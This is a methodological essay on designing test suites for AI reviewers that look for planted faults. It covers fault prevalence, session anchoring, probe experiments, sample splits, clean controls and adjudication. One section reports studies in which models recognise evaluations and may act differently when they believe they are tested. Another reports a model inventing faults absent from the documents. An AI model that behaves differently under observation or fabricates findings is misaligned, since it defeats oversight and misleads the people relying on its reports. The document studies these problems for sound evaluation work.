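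Another explanation, from Deshpande and colleagues, is that more benign examples help a model tell normal behaviour from hacking. This is plausible and fits the gain from larger clusters. Separate catch rates and false-alarm rates at each benign share would help to decide between the explanations. If the models are distinguishing hacks better, the catch rate should rise without a rise in the false-alarm rate.

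### Memory across a session

An agent that works through a suite in one session can see its earlier verdicts, as can a model that receives items one by one in the same conversation. Earlier scores can also reach a reviewer in ways that are easier to overlook. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that a score can persist as a tag on a revised document, a label from a previous pipeline stage or the result of an earlier round of self-evaluation.

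Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, ran the most direct test of the effect of earlier verdicts, using 12 models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered yes-or-no questions about code snippets, forum comments and meals. Each of the 63 test items appeared alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers. Those answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. Temkit ran every condition ten times and compared the most common answers.

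The earlier verdicts changed the most common answer in 15.3% of comparisons, and in 29% for code review, where the question was whether a snippet was ready for production. Human raters agreed least about the code items, so many of the changes were probably on questions without a clear answer. Items on which a model gave mixed answers when shown them alone shifted about twice as much as the others. Some of the changes must also be due to chance, since a model that answers "yes" six times in ten could easily do so four times in the next ten.

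Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as 50, so cutting sessions from 50 items to five would probably not remove the effect. In two models, it also made no difference whether five one-sided verdicts came at the start of a 50-question conversation, at the end or scattered through it. When Temkit replaced the earlier verdicts with trivia questions, the same two models shifted much less, which suggests that the judgements caused most of the shift.

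The direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit concludes that earlier verdicts push models toward "no", and that a run of "no" answers has the strongest effect. But under the paper's own definition of its score, the reported averages mean a shift toward "yes" after all three kinds of history. In a separate check of two models' word probabilities on the code items, "yes" also became more likely in every condition. The effects of a mostly "no" history and a mostly "yes" history differ by about 17 points or about 6, depending on which interpretation is right.

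Temkit also wrote the earlier answers into the conversation, all of them correct, whereas a reviewer in a real session produces its own answers, including mistakes. In a smaller experiment, three models judged 21 items in a row, giving their own answers throughout. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose steadily from 7% to 100%. Temkit interprets this as drift, but a reviewer with no memory would also have said "no" more often as the items got worse.

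### A threshold tuned on the suite

Fault prevalence can affect a reviewer's results even when the model sees each item alone. If the reviewer returns suspicion scores and a tester picks the cut-off that gives the fewest errors on the suite, the best cut-off is higher when faults are rarer. A tester who retuned the cut-off at each prevalence would therefore see the reviewer miss a larger share of faults when they were rare, which is the low-prevalence effect, even though its scores for the faulty items had not changed.

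Choosing a prompt by its accuracy on the suite also depends on how many of the modules are buggy. In Mahmud's balanced hardware test, GPT-4.1 was more accurate when it gave its reasoning before its verdict, but on a suite with more than about 85% buggy modules, the verdict-first prompt would be more accurate.

Keeping the same cut-off when prevalence changes can also make F1 misleading. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a diabetes model trained on data in which 21% of people had the condition and tested on data in which 49.5% did. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, a new method seemed to raise F1 by 0.089. The gain was an artefact, because 0.5 no longer suited the higher prevalence and any method that raised all the probabilities would have looked better.

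### The probe-item experiment

The makers of a suite can test whether the share of faulty items affects a reviewer. They place the same probe items in sessions where 10%, 50% or 90% of the other items, the filler, are faulty. They score only the probes, so any consistent difference in scores between sessions must come from the filler.

The probes themselves change the mix, so each session should contain only a few. With 20 filler items and two probes, the sessions would look like this:

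| Faulty filler | Clean filler | Probes | Faulty items overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 1 faulty, 1 clean | 14% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 faulty, 1 clean | 50% |
| 18 | 2 | 1 faulty, 1 clean | 86% |

Forty faulty and 40 clean probes would need 40 sessions of each kind, 120 in all. The makers can reuse filler across sessions, as long as the reviewer starts each one afresh.

The filler should differ between sessions only in its faults. If each filler item has a faulty version and an otherwise identical clean one, the test makers can swap them without changing the subject, length or order. The two probes in a session should come from different originals, because a reviewer that saw both versions of the same item could find the fault by comparing them. Each probe should keep the same position in all three mixes, after at least five filler items, and the faulty probe should come first in half of the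 sessions.

It makes sense to choose probes that the reviewer sometimes gets wrong. A blatant fault that it catches every time can't reveal a looser criterion and may be too easy to reveal a stricter one. The reviewer should also run as it will in real use, with the same batch size, memory and tools, and with feedback only if real users will give it.

Two extra runs make the results easier to interpret. In one, the reviewer sees each probe alone, which separates the effect of having any filler from the effect of its mix. In the other, the test's makers repeat the 50% sessions unchanged to see how many verdicts change by chance. When Deshpande and colleagues ran the same models three times on TRACE, agreement between runs averaged about 90%, so a change in a tenth of the verdicts might be due to chance.

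The makers then compare the catch rate and the false-alarm rate on the probes across the three mixes. These invented results show four patterns they might find:

| Catch rate, 10% → 90% faulty filler | False-alarm rate, 10% → 90% faulty filler | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 75% → 75% | 10% → 10% | No response to the mix |
| 65% → 85% | 5% → 20% | Stricter when faults are rare, as people often are |
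| 85% → 65% | 20% → 5% | Stricter when faults are common, through contrast or a quota |
| 85% → 65% | 5% → 20% | Worse at telling faulty items from clean ones when faults are common |

The makers should report whether each difference is positive or negative. In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of neighbouring documents by the absolute difference between two average scores. An absolute difference can't distinguish the second pattern from the third, and chance alone will almost always make it greater than zero. Because verdicts from the same session may influence each other, the makers should also calculate uncertainty by resampling whole sessions rather than single verdicts.

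If the probes show a shift, the simplest remedy is to use a fresh context for every item, as Temkit recommends. This works only if the real reviewer will also start afresh each time. If a deployed agent will review hundreds of files in one session, testing it on single items doesn't measure how it performs under those conditions, so the suite has to match both the length of the real sessions and their mix of faulty and clean work.

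## Choosing the share of faulty items and how to present them

If 2% of real analyses are faulty, a test suite that matches this share needs 4,900 clean analyses for every 100 faulty ones, and someone has to check that each clean one is sound. A balanced suite, in which half the items are faulty, needs only 100 clean ones. It measures the catch rate and the false-alarm rate with far less checking, but the unusually high share of faults may change how the reviewer behaves.

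### Balanced and realistic suites

Companies that make software for marking possible tumours on scans face the same choice when they test how well radiologists work with it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates this software, and its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) lets companies use test sets with extra diseased cases, because a field trial for a rare disease could need too many patients. It also warns of context bias, which means that radiologists who realise disease is unusually common in the set may read the scans differently.

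Gallas, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of prevalence and case distribution in lab-based diagnostic imaging studies*, ran five studies with different shares of cancers, each with 20 radiologists. The AUC differed by at most 0.02, but the radiologists caught more cancers and raised more false alarms when cancer was more common. So a balanced suite can measure fairly well how human reviewers tell faulty items from clean ones, but their miss and false-alarm rates may be different in everyday work.

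The usual compromise is to run a balanced suite for the main estimates and a smaller low-prevalence suite to check that those estimates hold when faults are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), a hospital study of mammograms, used this design. Six radiologists each took about three hours to read 100 cases in the balanced session. At that speed, a laboratory session with 50 cancers at 1% prevalence would have taken each of them about 150 hours. The study instead added test cases to the clinic's normal workload, so the clinic's own patients made up the clean majority. This raised the share of cancers in the workload only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing a test case.

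Testers can do the same with an AI reviewer. For example, they could mix 40 faulty and 40 clean items from a balanced suite into 720 pieces of ordinary work, so that 5% of the 800 items have a planted fault. They would score only the 80 items from the suite, so nobody would have to check the other 720 carefully. Some of those 720 will have real faults, which raises the prevalence a little. If the catch rate is around 70%, testers using 40 faults should be able to detect a drop of 20 points but could easily miss one of 10.

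This second run is worth doing only if the mix of faulty and clean items can affect the reviewer. It can't when a model receives each item in a fresh call with fixed instructions.

The FDA also permits "stress tests" with harder cases than usual, but advises against adding cases based on how the software performed on them. The same caution applies to planted faults. Items that a reviewer sometimes gets wrong are useful for comparing its behaviour at two different shares of faulty items, but a suite made up of them would give inaccurate detection and false-alarm rates.

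### The best split for a fixed total

Medical researchers commonly recruit equal numbers of patients and healthy controls. Janes and Pepe show in *The optimal ratio of cases to controls for estimating the classification accuracy* that a different ratio can be better for measuring how well a test classifies people.

Suppose that a suite has n₁ faulty items and n₀ clean ones, and that the reviewer has a catch rate of Se and a specificity of Sp. The variance of the estimate of Youden's J (the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate) is

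Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀.

One more faulty item reduces the first term by about Se(1 − Se)/n₁², and one more clean item reduces the second by about Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀². If one of these reductions is larger, the tester can improve the estimate by swapping an item of one kind for an item of the other. The best split is therefore where they are equal:

n₁/n₀ = √[Se(1 − Se)] / √[Sp(1 − Sp)].

The rate closer to 50% is harder to estimate precisely, so it should get more items. With a catch rate of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, the best split of 300 items is about 203 faulty and 97 clean, a ratio of about 2.1. The standard error of J (catch rate plus specificity minus 1) is then 0.039, compared with 0.041 for 150 of each. An even split would need about 338 items to match the best split's precision.

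Estimating precision calls for a very different split. At a prevalence of p, the odds that a flag is right are

[p/(1 − p)] × [Se/(1 − Sp)].

This estimate depends on the percentage error in each rate, and a low false-alarm rate is hard to measure in percentage terms. With 97 clean items, the tester would expect about five false alarms, and two more or fewer would change the estimated rate by 40%. The best ratio for precision is

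n₁/n₀ = √[(1 − Se)/Se] / √[Sp/(1 − Sp)],

which is about 0.15 here. Of the 300 items, 261 (87%) should be clean. The ratio doesn't depend on p, as long as the tester treats p as known, but the choice matters most when faults are rare and false alarms make up a large share of the flags.

The table compares four ways to divide the 300 items. At 5% prevalence, this reviewer's precision is about 42%.

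| Faulty items | Clean items | Standard error of J | Standard error of precision at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203 | 97 | 0.039 | 0.109 |
| 150 | 150 | 0.041 | 0.088 |
| 39 | 261 | 0.075 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 285 | 0.119 | 0.075 |

A realistic suite with 15 faulty items estimates precision almost as well as the best split does, but its standard error for J is three times the minimum. For a tester who wants both numbers, the even split is a sensible choice. (The formulas assume large samples, so they are only rough when a suite produces a handful of false alarms or misses.)

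A team that wants to estimate the expected cost of errors should choose the split between faulty and clean items based partly on how much misses and false alarms cost. If 5% of real items are faulty and a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the best split is about 158 faulty items and 142 clean ones. If a clean control costs four times as much to prepare as a faulty item, a team with a fixed budget should double the ratio of faulty to clean items it would otherwise use.

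All these formulas require the tester to know the reviewer's rates, which the suite is meant to measure. *Optimal sampling ratios in comparative diagnostic trials* (2012) proposes starting with a guess, estimating the rates from the first results and then recalculating the ratio for the remaining items. A suite in which every faulty item has a matched clean twin has an even split anyway, which reduces precision only slightly in this example.

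### One fault per item or several

Planting several faults in each item saves money because one review tests for all of them. Litvak planted ten errors per paper, so testing each system on 100 errors took only ten reviews.

Such items need to be scored fault by fault, however, because almost any reviewer will find something wrong with them. If a reviewer catches each fault independently with probability q, the chance that it catches at least one of k faults is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. A reviewer that catches 30% of faults would therefore flag 97% of items that contain ten. But scoring by fault penalizes a reviewer that reports only its five most serious concerns, because it can catch at most half of ten faults.

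One fault in an item can also affect whether a reviewer catches the others. After finding a contradiction, a reviewer might check everything else more closely, or it might decide that this is enough to reject the paper and stop. Zubeldia and colleagues spread 12 errors across three copies of each paper, because they considered four errors per copy more typical of real papers than 12. The severity of the other errors in a copy made no measurable difference to whether a reviewer caught a given error. They acknowledge that this doesn't show whether the presence of other errors matters, because they had no copies with a single error.

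*Not Search, But Scan* (2026), a benchmark of errors in academic papers, avoids the problem by putting each error in a separate copy. Its instructions for generating errors also forbid two errors in the same sentence. One fault per item is the better default when the suite reports how often a reviewer flags faulty items. Several faults per item can make sense if real submissions contain that many, or if the main aim is to find which kinds of fault a reviewer misses.

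A high density of faults can also reveal that a paper is a test. Real papers have flaws, but few have an impossible percentage, a reversed conclusion and a misquoted source within three pages. Bizarre faults may have a similar effect. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro searched 60 documents for 180 planted faults, some of them absurd insertions. It reported a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", which resembled the planted absurdities but appeared in none of the documents. The model had apparently inferred, from the documents or the prompt, what kind of fault the test used.

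### Whether reviewers recognise a test

AI models can often tell tests from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of chats and agents' work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

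The models may have relied partly on writing style. In a separate comparison of records from real use, the model that produced a record accounted for 11% of the variation in the judges' answers. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's records the most like real use. If all the items in a suite come from one model, the suite could therefore look more or less like a test for reasons unrelated to its faults.

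Recognising a test when asked is different from acting on that recognition during a review. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

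None of these results come from reviewers looking for planted faults. A reviewer that recognises such a test has reason to expect faults, so it will probably flag items on weaker evidence, catching more faults and raising more false alarms than it would in real work. Clean controls would record the extra false alarms but couldn't show that the test had caused them.

One way to check whether the reviewer is reacting to the test is to compare how often it flags the clean controls with how often it flags similar work in normal use. Some of the ordinary work will be faulty, so the reviewer should flag it at least as often as the controls. If it flags the controls more often, it may be reacting to the test.

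Testers can also measure how recognisable their suite is by giving a separate copy of the model a mixture of suite items and real ones and asking which come from a test. They should use a separate copy because asking during the review would reveal the test. They should also try several wordings, because Li and colleagues found that questions which worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another. If the model can pick out the suite items, the testers can look for clues in them, such as a folder called "benchmark" or a prompt that no real user would write.

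### What the reviewer is told

Expectations can change how closely people look at the same material. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* analyses two experiments by Reed and colleagues, each with 22 experienced radiologists and 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal. Reed's team told the radiologists that 9, 15 or 22 of the images were abnormal. The radiologists spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when they expected 9 abnormal ones, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 22.

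Some researchers therefore tell everyone the true mix. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a study with 129 malignant and 129 benign cases, the researchers told readers that about half were malignant to avoid the distortion that undisclosed enrichment can cause. Disclosure gives all readers the same expectation, which helps when comparing two tools. But it doesn't recreate a clinic where cancer is rare, so the catch rate may still be too high.

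For AI reviewers, describing the kind of fault seems to matter more than stating how common faults are. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers. Two open-weight models caught 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the paper, for instance by comparing numbers in the abstract with the tables. Those checks closely matched the kinds of error Alharbi had planted. Alharbi used the cross-checking prompt only on papers with planted errors, so the experiment can't show whether that prompt also increased false alarms.

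Zubeldia and colleagues found a larger effect with Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, it caught 29% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 34% in machine-learning papers. With detailed instructions for checking citations, numbers, mathematics and general problems, it caught 61% and 73%. The benchmark's errors were of the same four types. On the astrophysics papers, the agent wrote 21 multi-line Python scripts with the detailed instructions and none with the short request, although it had the same tools both times. In both fields, adjudicators judged a smaller share of its flags on untouched papers to be false when it had the detailed instructions, so the gain doesn't seem to come from indiscriminate flagging.

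Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, ran a more direct test of the effect of naming the fault, with clean controls. Their faults were ten kinds of covert manipulation in chatbot replies, such as undisclosed advertising, fake claims of consensus and appeals to guilt. They generated 4,000 replies, half of them manipulative. In one condition, they described to the AI judge the particular kind of manipulation to look for. In another, they asked it only whether the reply was manipulative. They also ran three of the models with a prompt that described all ten kinds.

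| Model | Misses / false alarms, kind named | Misses / false alarms, all ten listed | Misses / false alarms, no kind named |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 22% / 10% | 33% / 13% | 52% / 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% / 15% | Not tested | 2% / 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12% / 10% | 9% / 29% | 20% / 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% / 11% | 18% / 21% | 27% / 10% |

When the models were not told what kind of fault to look for, o3 applied a much stricter threshold for flagging and missed more than half of the manipulative replies, while Claude Opus 4 applied a much looser one and flagged two thirds of the clean replies. GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, changed less, but it still missed 50% more manipulative replies than when the kind was named.

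Some of the false alarms may be labelling errors. A reply without the kind of manipulation the researchers meant to induce could still contain another kind, and a judge with the general prompt would be right to flag it. Srivastav and colleagues accept this, but they also found false alarms on harmless replies. Labelling errors are a less likely explanation for the misses, since the manipulation was meant to be obvious.

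Srivastav and colleagues conclude that listing all ten kinds of fault improves detection compared with naming none, because it raises F1, but this is doubtful for the two GPT models. Each model's J was almost the same under both prompts (0.62 and 0.61 for GPT-4.1, 0.61 and 0.63 for GPT-5.4), so the list mostly replaced misses with false alarms. When half the items are faulty, that raises F1.

The prompt in the main run should therefore reveal only what the reviewer will know in real use. If users will ask for a general review, the tester shouldn't mention fabricated coefficients. The tester also shouldn't say that every item contains a fault, since the clean controls don't. A second run with a prompt that names the fault can help explain the misses. When Srivastav and colleagues told o3 what to look for, it still missed 22% of the manipulative replies, which suggests that it couldn't recognise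 them as manipulation. It missed 52% with the general prompt, so better instructions might prevent many of the misses that make up the 30-point difference.

### Order, session length and randomisation

A reviewer's performance may improve or worsen over a long series of items. If most of the subtle faults come late, a tester could attribute misses to the difficulty of the faults when fatigue caused them. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* traces research on this problem to radar operators in the Second World War, whose detection declined within a 30-minute session. The decline is steeper when items come quickly and targets are hard to see. A reader's expectations may also change during a session with extra faulty items, as the reader discovers how common the faults are.

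The FDA recommends randomising readers, cases and reading conditions, and suggests the Latin square as one method. For example, a tester can divide the items into four blocks and give them to four reviewers in the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each block then appears once in each position, so a decline in reviewers' performance over the session affects all four blocks about equally. The tester can also measure the decline by comparing results from the first and last positions. Each block should contain a similar mix of faulty and clean items, shuffled separately for each reviewer.

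People can also keep count. A reviewer who knows that exactly 50 of 100 items are faulty, and has already flagged 45 of the first 60, will expect few faults among the last 40. The tester can prevent this by saying "about half" and letting the exact number vary between sessions.

When people read the same cases twice, for example with and without an AI assistant, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that they don't remember the cases. It also describes a cross-over design, in which half the cases come with assistance in the first session and the other half in the second. An AI reviewer can repeat the cases without the four-week wait, as long as it starts with a fresh context and the tester deletes any notes or memory files it kept from the first run.

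Order can affect an AI reviewer only when it handles several items in one session or prompt. Its performance on a few items may not carry over to many. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Gemini found 50% of the planted faults when it received one document at a time and 2.8% when it received large batches. By recording each item's position, the tester can see whether the reviewer gets gradually worse over a long session or starts missing almost everything after a certain point.

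## Finding clean controls and checking that they are clean

An objection to a clean control is a false alarm only if the control is sound. The makers of a suite can take real work and assume it is sound, choose work that has passed tests or expert review, or write new items. Any of these controls can still contain faults, and finding one lowers the reviewer's score.

### Sources of clean items

Real work takes little effort to collect and resembles what the reviewer will see in use, but it is rarely free of mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 over papers from leading AI conferences and journals. The checker flagged an average of 5.9 objective mistakes per NeurIPS 2025 paper. Human experts reviewed 316 of its flags and confirmed 263. If that share holds generally, the average NeurIPS 2025 paper contained about five real mistakes.

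A practical definition of a "clean" control is a paper with none of the faults the suite tests for, since hardly any paper is free of every mistake. In the running example of fabricated regression coefficients, the suite's makers can check each sound analysis by running its script and comparing the output with the reported coefficients. They don't need to judge the rest of the analysis.

Passing a set of tests is stronger evidence, but only for what the tests cover. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated Jin and Chen's code-review experiment with six newer models and audited the programs first. For one of the three Python benchmarks, the published checking code defined its tests but never ran them. Farrag ran the strongest public tests available and dropped programs whose labels disagreed with the results. Farrag then looked for inputs that would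 make the remaining "correct" programs fail, checking every one that a model had rejected when asked for an explanation and a fix, and found defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit.

With the original scoring, the models seemed to reject 20.3% of correct programs. On the audited programs with corrected labels, they rejected 5.9%. Part of the gap may come from using a different set of programs. The original set repeated many programs (533 pairs in one benchmark covered only 91 distinct tasks), so one wrong label could count against a reviewer several times.

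Experts miss faults too. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write up medical consultations, cites a vendor's comparison in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the reviewer's extra findings may be wrong. If all its findings were right and included everything the clinicians found, about one in five of the notes that the clinicians passed contained an error.

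Test makers who write their own items can make them correct by construction, as Mohammadi did by scripting a customer-support agent. Asking a language model to write the items is riskier because its work contains faults. Items written for a test may also be tidier than real work, which would make the measured false-alarm rate too low.

In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Code Review*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced SWR-Bench, a benchmark of pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from 12 open-source Python projects. They kept only pull requests with at least one review comment, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro read each discussion three times, looking for suggestions that had led the developer to change the code. Pull requests with no such suggestion became candidates for clean controls.

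To remove candidates with problems that the human reviewers had missed, Zeng and colleagues used the SZZ algorithm, which traces a later bug fix back to the change that introduced the bug. They also resampled the clean pull requests to match the faulty ones in size, so that an AI reviewer couldn't tell them apart by measures such as the number of changed lines. The final 500 clean pull requests add 113 lines on average, and the 500 faulty ones add 124.

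This is more care than most suites take, but some faults could still get through. A developer may have ignored a valid comment, and SZZ can find only faults that someone has since fixed. Graduate students also checked 1,000 candidates of each kind by hand, but Zeng and colleagues' stated aims for this check concern only the faulty ones.

### Hard clean controls

Sound work can look wrong. For example, an analysis may drop a third of its data for a reason given in its preregistration, or report a coefficient whose sign is surprising but matches its script's output. Such items are hard clean controls, and they test whether a reviewer checks a suspected error before reporting it.

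People who build benchmarks can mistake unusual work for faulty work. *CodeReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI code-review tools, lists some questionable entries in its answer key of 136 issues. One is for using a Python 3.13 feature in a project that targets Python 3.13, and another is for a method that the code's author deliberately left unimplemented.

Recent work, such as a sound tutorial about a new tool, could also be a hard control for an older model, which might claim that the tool doesn't exist. In Song's study of AI reviewers, reviews by a different model produced 1,995 findings that matched no planted error, and 136 of these claimed that some tool or feature didn't exist, perhaps because the reviewer's training data didn't include it. (Song sorted the findings by keyword and didn't validate the sorting.)

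The false-alarm rate can depend heavily on the share of hard controls. A reviewer that flags 3% of ordinary controls and 30% of hard ones has a false-alarm rate of 5.7% if a tenth of the controls are hard and 16.5% if half are. Either figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the controls were, so the test's makers should say where the controls came from and who or what checked them, and give separate rates for ordinary and hard ones.

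One way to find hard controls is to ask experts for work they once questioned and then found to be correct. Collecting items that the reviewer under test has already flagged would bias the result against that reviewer.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, give an example of how much rates can differ between kinds of control. They changed one fact in the source passages for each question and had three AI models answer from the altered passages. The same models then judged the answers against the original passages. Answers that avoided the planted falsehood served as the controls, and these are the main kinds:

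| How the answer avoided the planted falsehood | Verdicts | Apparent false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the original fact | 42 | 0% |
| Was off-topic or unusable | 606 | 4% |
| Refused, or called the evidence insufficient | 376 | 35% |
| Reported that the passages conflicted | 51 | 90% |

The overall rate of about 19% isn't representative of any of these groups. A high rate can mean that the judges are easily fooled or that the controls aren't clean, and here the second explanation seems to fit better. Selvam and Ghosh had people check 25 of the apparent false alarms, and none turned out to be a real false alarm. In 22 cases the answer contained some other real error, and the other three were mislabelled or unclear. The 25 were not a random sample, so they don't show what share of all the flags was right.

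### Hidden faults and adjudication

Suppose that a share h of the controls contain a real fault that nobody has noticed. If C is the catch rate and F the true false-alarm rate, and hidden faults are as easy to catch as planted ones, then

measured false-alarm rate = hC + (1 − h)F.

If 10% of the controls contain hidden faults, a reviewer that catches 70% of faults and flags 5% of sound items will have a measured false-alarm rate of 7% + 4.5% = 11.5%, more than twice its true rate. A better reviewer that catches 95% of faults and flags the same 5% of sound items would have a measured rate of 14% and look worse.

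The remedy is adjudication, in which someone checks whether each flag on a control is right. For example, if 20 of a suite's 200 controls have hidden faults, the reviewer might flag 14 of those and nine of the 180 sound controls. Once the adjudicator confirms those 14 flags, the makers remove the faulty controls they identified, leaving nine false alarms on 186 controls, or 4.8%. This is slightly below the 5% rate on sound controls because the 186 still include six faulty controls that the reviewer didn't flag and nobody checked.

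Those six distort the results more if the makers also use the adjudicated items to measure catches. Moving the 14 confirmed items to the faulty group would add 14 catches and no misses. If the reviewer had caught 70 of 100 planted faults, its measured catch rate would rise from 70% to 74%, even though it had also caught 70% of the hidden faults.

They can also distort a comparison. Suppose a second reviewer with the same abilities takes the corrected suite, but nobody checks its flags. It flags about four of the six remaining hidden faults and nine sound controls. All of these count as false alarms, so its measured false-alarm rate is 7%. The first reviewer scores better only because someone checked its flags.

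Medical researchers have a similar method called discrepancy analysis, in which only patients with conflicting test results get a further test. This method is biased, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, notes that statisticians typically advise against it.

Farrag's search for failing inputs has a mild form of this bias. It covered programs that any of the six models had rejected under the explain-and-fix prompt, so it didn't favour one model. But it left out programs rejected only under the bare-verdict prompt, and those rejections counted as false even if the program was defective. The bare-verdict rate of 3.7% may therefore be slightly too high compared with the 5.9% for explain-and-fix.

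A fairer procedure is to pool the flags from all reviewers and prompts and adjudicate them without knowing which reviewer raised each one. The adjudicators should also check a random sample of the controls that nobody flagged. In the example with one reviewer, checking 60 of the 177 unflagged controls would find about two of the six hidden faults. That is too few for a precise estimate, but enough to show that the unflagged controls aren't all clean.

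Adjudicators sometimes wrongly agree with a flag because it sounds plausible. In *One note in three*, two human raters rejected only one item in 46, and the study acknowledges that they may simply have gone along with the flags. Including some flags known to be wrong would test for this. Farrag ran a similar test on AI judges of bug explanations, rewriting 30 correct explanations to blame a line unrelated to the bug. The judges rejected all 30 altered explanations and accepted 30 genuine ones.

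### *Auditing AI peer reviewers*

In their test of AI peer reviewers, Zubeldia and colleagues judged whether flags raised on untouched papers were correct. They used 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from one day in July, all published after the models' knowledge cut-offs. Another AI model inserted 357 errors by editing the papers' source text. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as consistency, and ranged from subtle to blatant. One subtle error changed 0.34 to 0.35 in an abstract, while a blatant one gave two shares that added to 115%. A program rejected any edit that left the text unchanged or stopped the paper from compiling.

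Twelve systems reviewed the papers. Eight came from running GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the agent Claude Code each with two prompts, one of a single sentence and one of almost 6,000 words. The other four were three publicly available reviewers and Skepthical, a multi-agent reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built.

A panel of three AI models decided which planted errors each review had caught. One of the researchers independently judged the reviews of one paper and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel counted a catch that the researcher rejected, so the catch rates may be slightly too high.

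The untouched copies needed a different procedure, because no answer key existed. GPT-4.1 first picked out the clear objections in each review, leaving out tentative ones, and sorted them by type. The check then depended on the type:

- **Citations:** two AI judges compared the objection with the cited paper, and a third broke ties.
- **Numbers:** GPT-4.1 turned the objection into a calculation, which a Python program ran.
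- **Mathematics:** Skepthical's own mathematics module, which uses computer algebra, checked the objection.
- **General matters:** three AI judges read the paper and voted.

The adjudicators classified each objection as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous. The table gives the catch rates and, for untouched papers, the share of flags that the adjudicators judged false.

| System | Errors caught, astrophysics | Errors caught, machine learning | False share of flags, astrophysics | False share of flags, machine learning |
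|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
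| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the three public reviewers, caught 40.7% of the astrophysics errors and did not review the machine-learning papers. The other two are small models trained for reviewing. They caught less than 3% of the errors in either field and had the highest false shares.

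A low false share doesn't always mean good reviewing. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest false share on astrophysics with the one-sentence prompt, but it caught only 37% of the errors. With that prompt, the single models raised almost no objections to mathematics or numbers, and mathematical objections were the type most often wrong.

Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word prompt that listed the four kinds of error without detailed instructions for checking them. On astrophysics, GPT-5.5 caught 68.9% of the errors with this prompt and 61.3% with the long one, but 17.1% of its flags were false, compared with 3.4% for the long prompt. Telling the model what to look for may have made it raise more objections, both valid and invalid, while the detailed instructions seem to have helped it discard the invalid ones.

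The false shares are less reliable than the catch rates. When the judges matched reviews to planted errors, the correlation between any two judges' votes was at least 0.90. For general objections to untouched papers, it was between 0.32 and 0.58, and no human checked the outcomes. Using Skepthical's module as the judge of mathematics could also favour Skepthical. If the module misreads an equation, it could help Skepthical raise a false objection and then, as judge, confirm it. The same mistake could turn another system's correct objection into a false positive.

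Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 untouched astrophysics papers, and the adjudicators judged only three of them clearly false. The rest were confirmed or ambiguous, so these papers were clean only in the sense that nobody had planted faults in them. Ambiguous flags count in the total but not as false, which lowers the false share. Reporting that share twice, counting ambiguous flags first as right and then as false, would show how much they affect it.

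### Units for counting false alarms

The opening section gave the false share of GPT-5.5's flags on the 15 untouched machine-learning papers. The same counts can be expressed in several ways, and the choice affects which prompt looks better:

| Measure | One-sentence prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All flags | 131 | 69 |
| False flags | 12 | 9 |
| Flags per paper | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| False flags per paper | 0.8 | 0.6 |
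| False share of flags | 9% | 13% |

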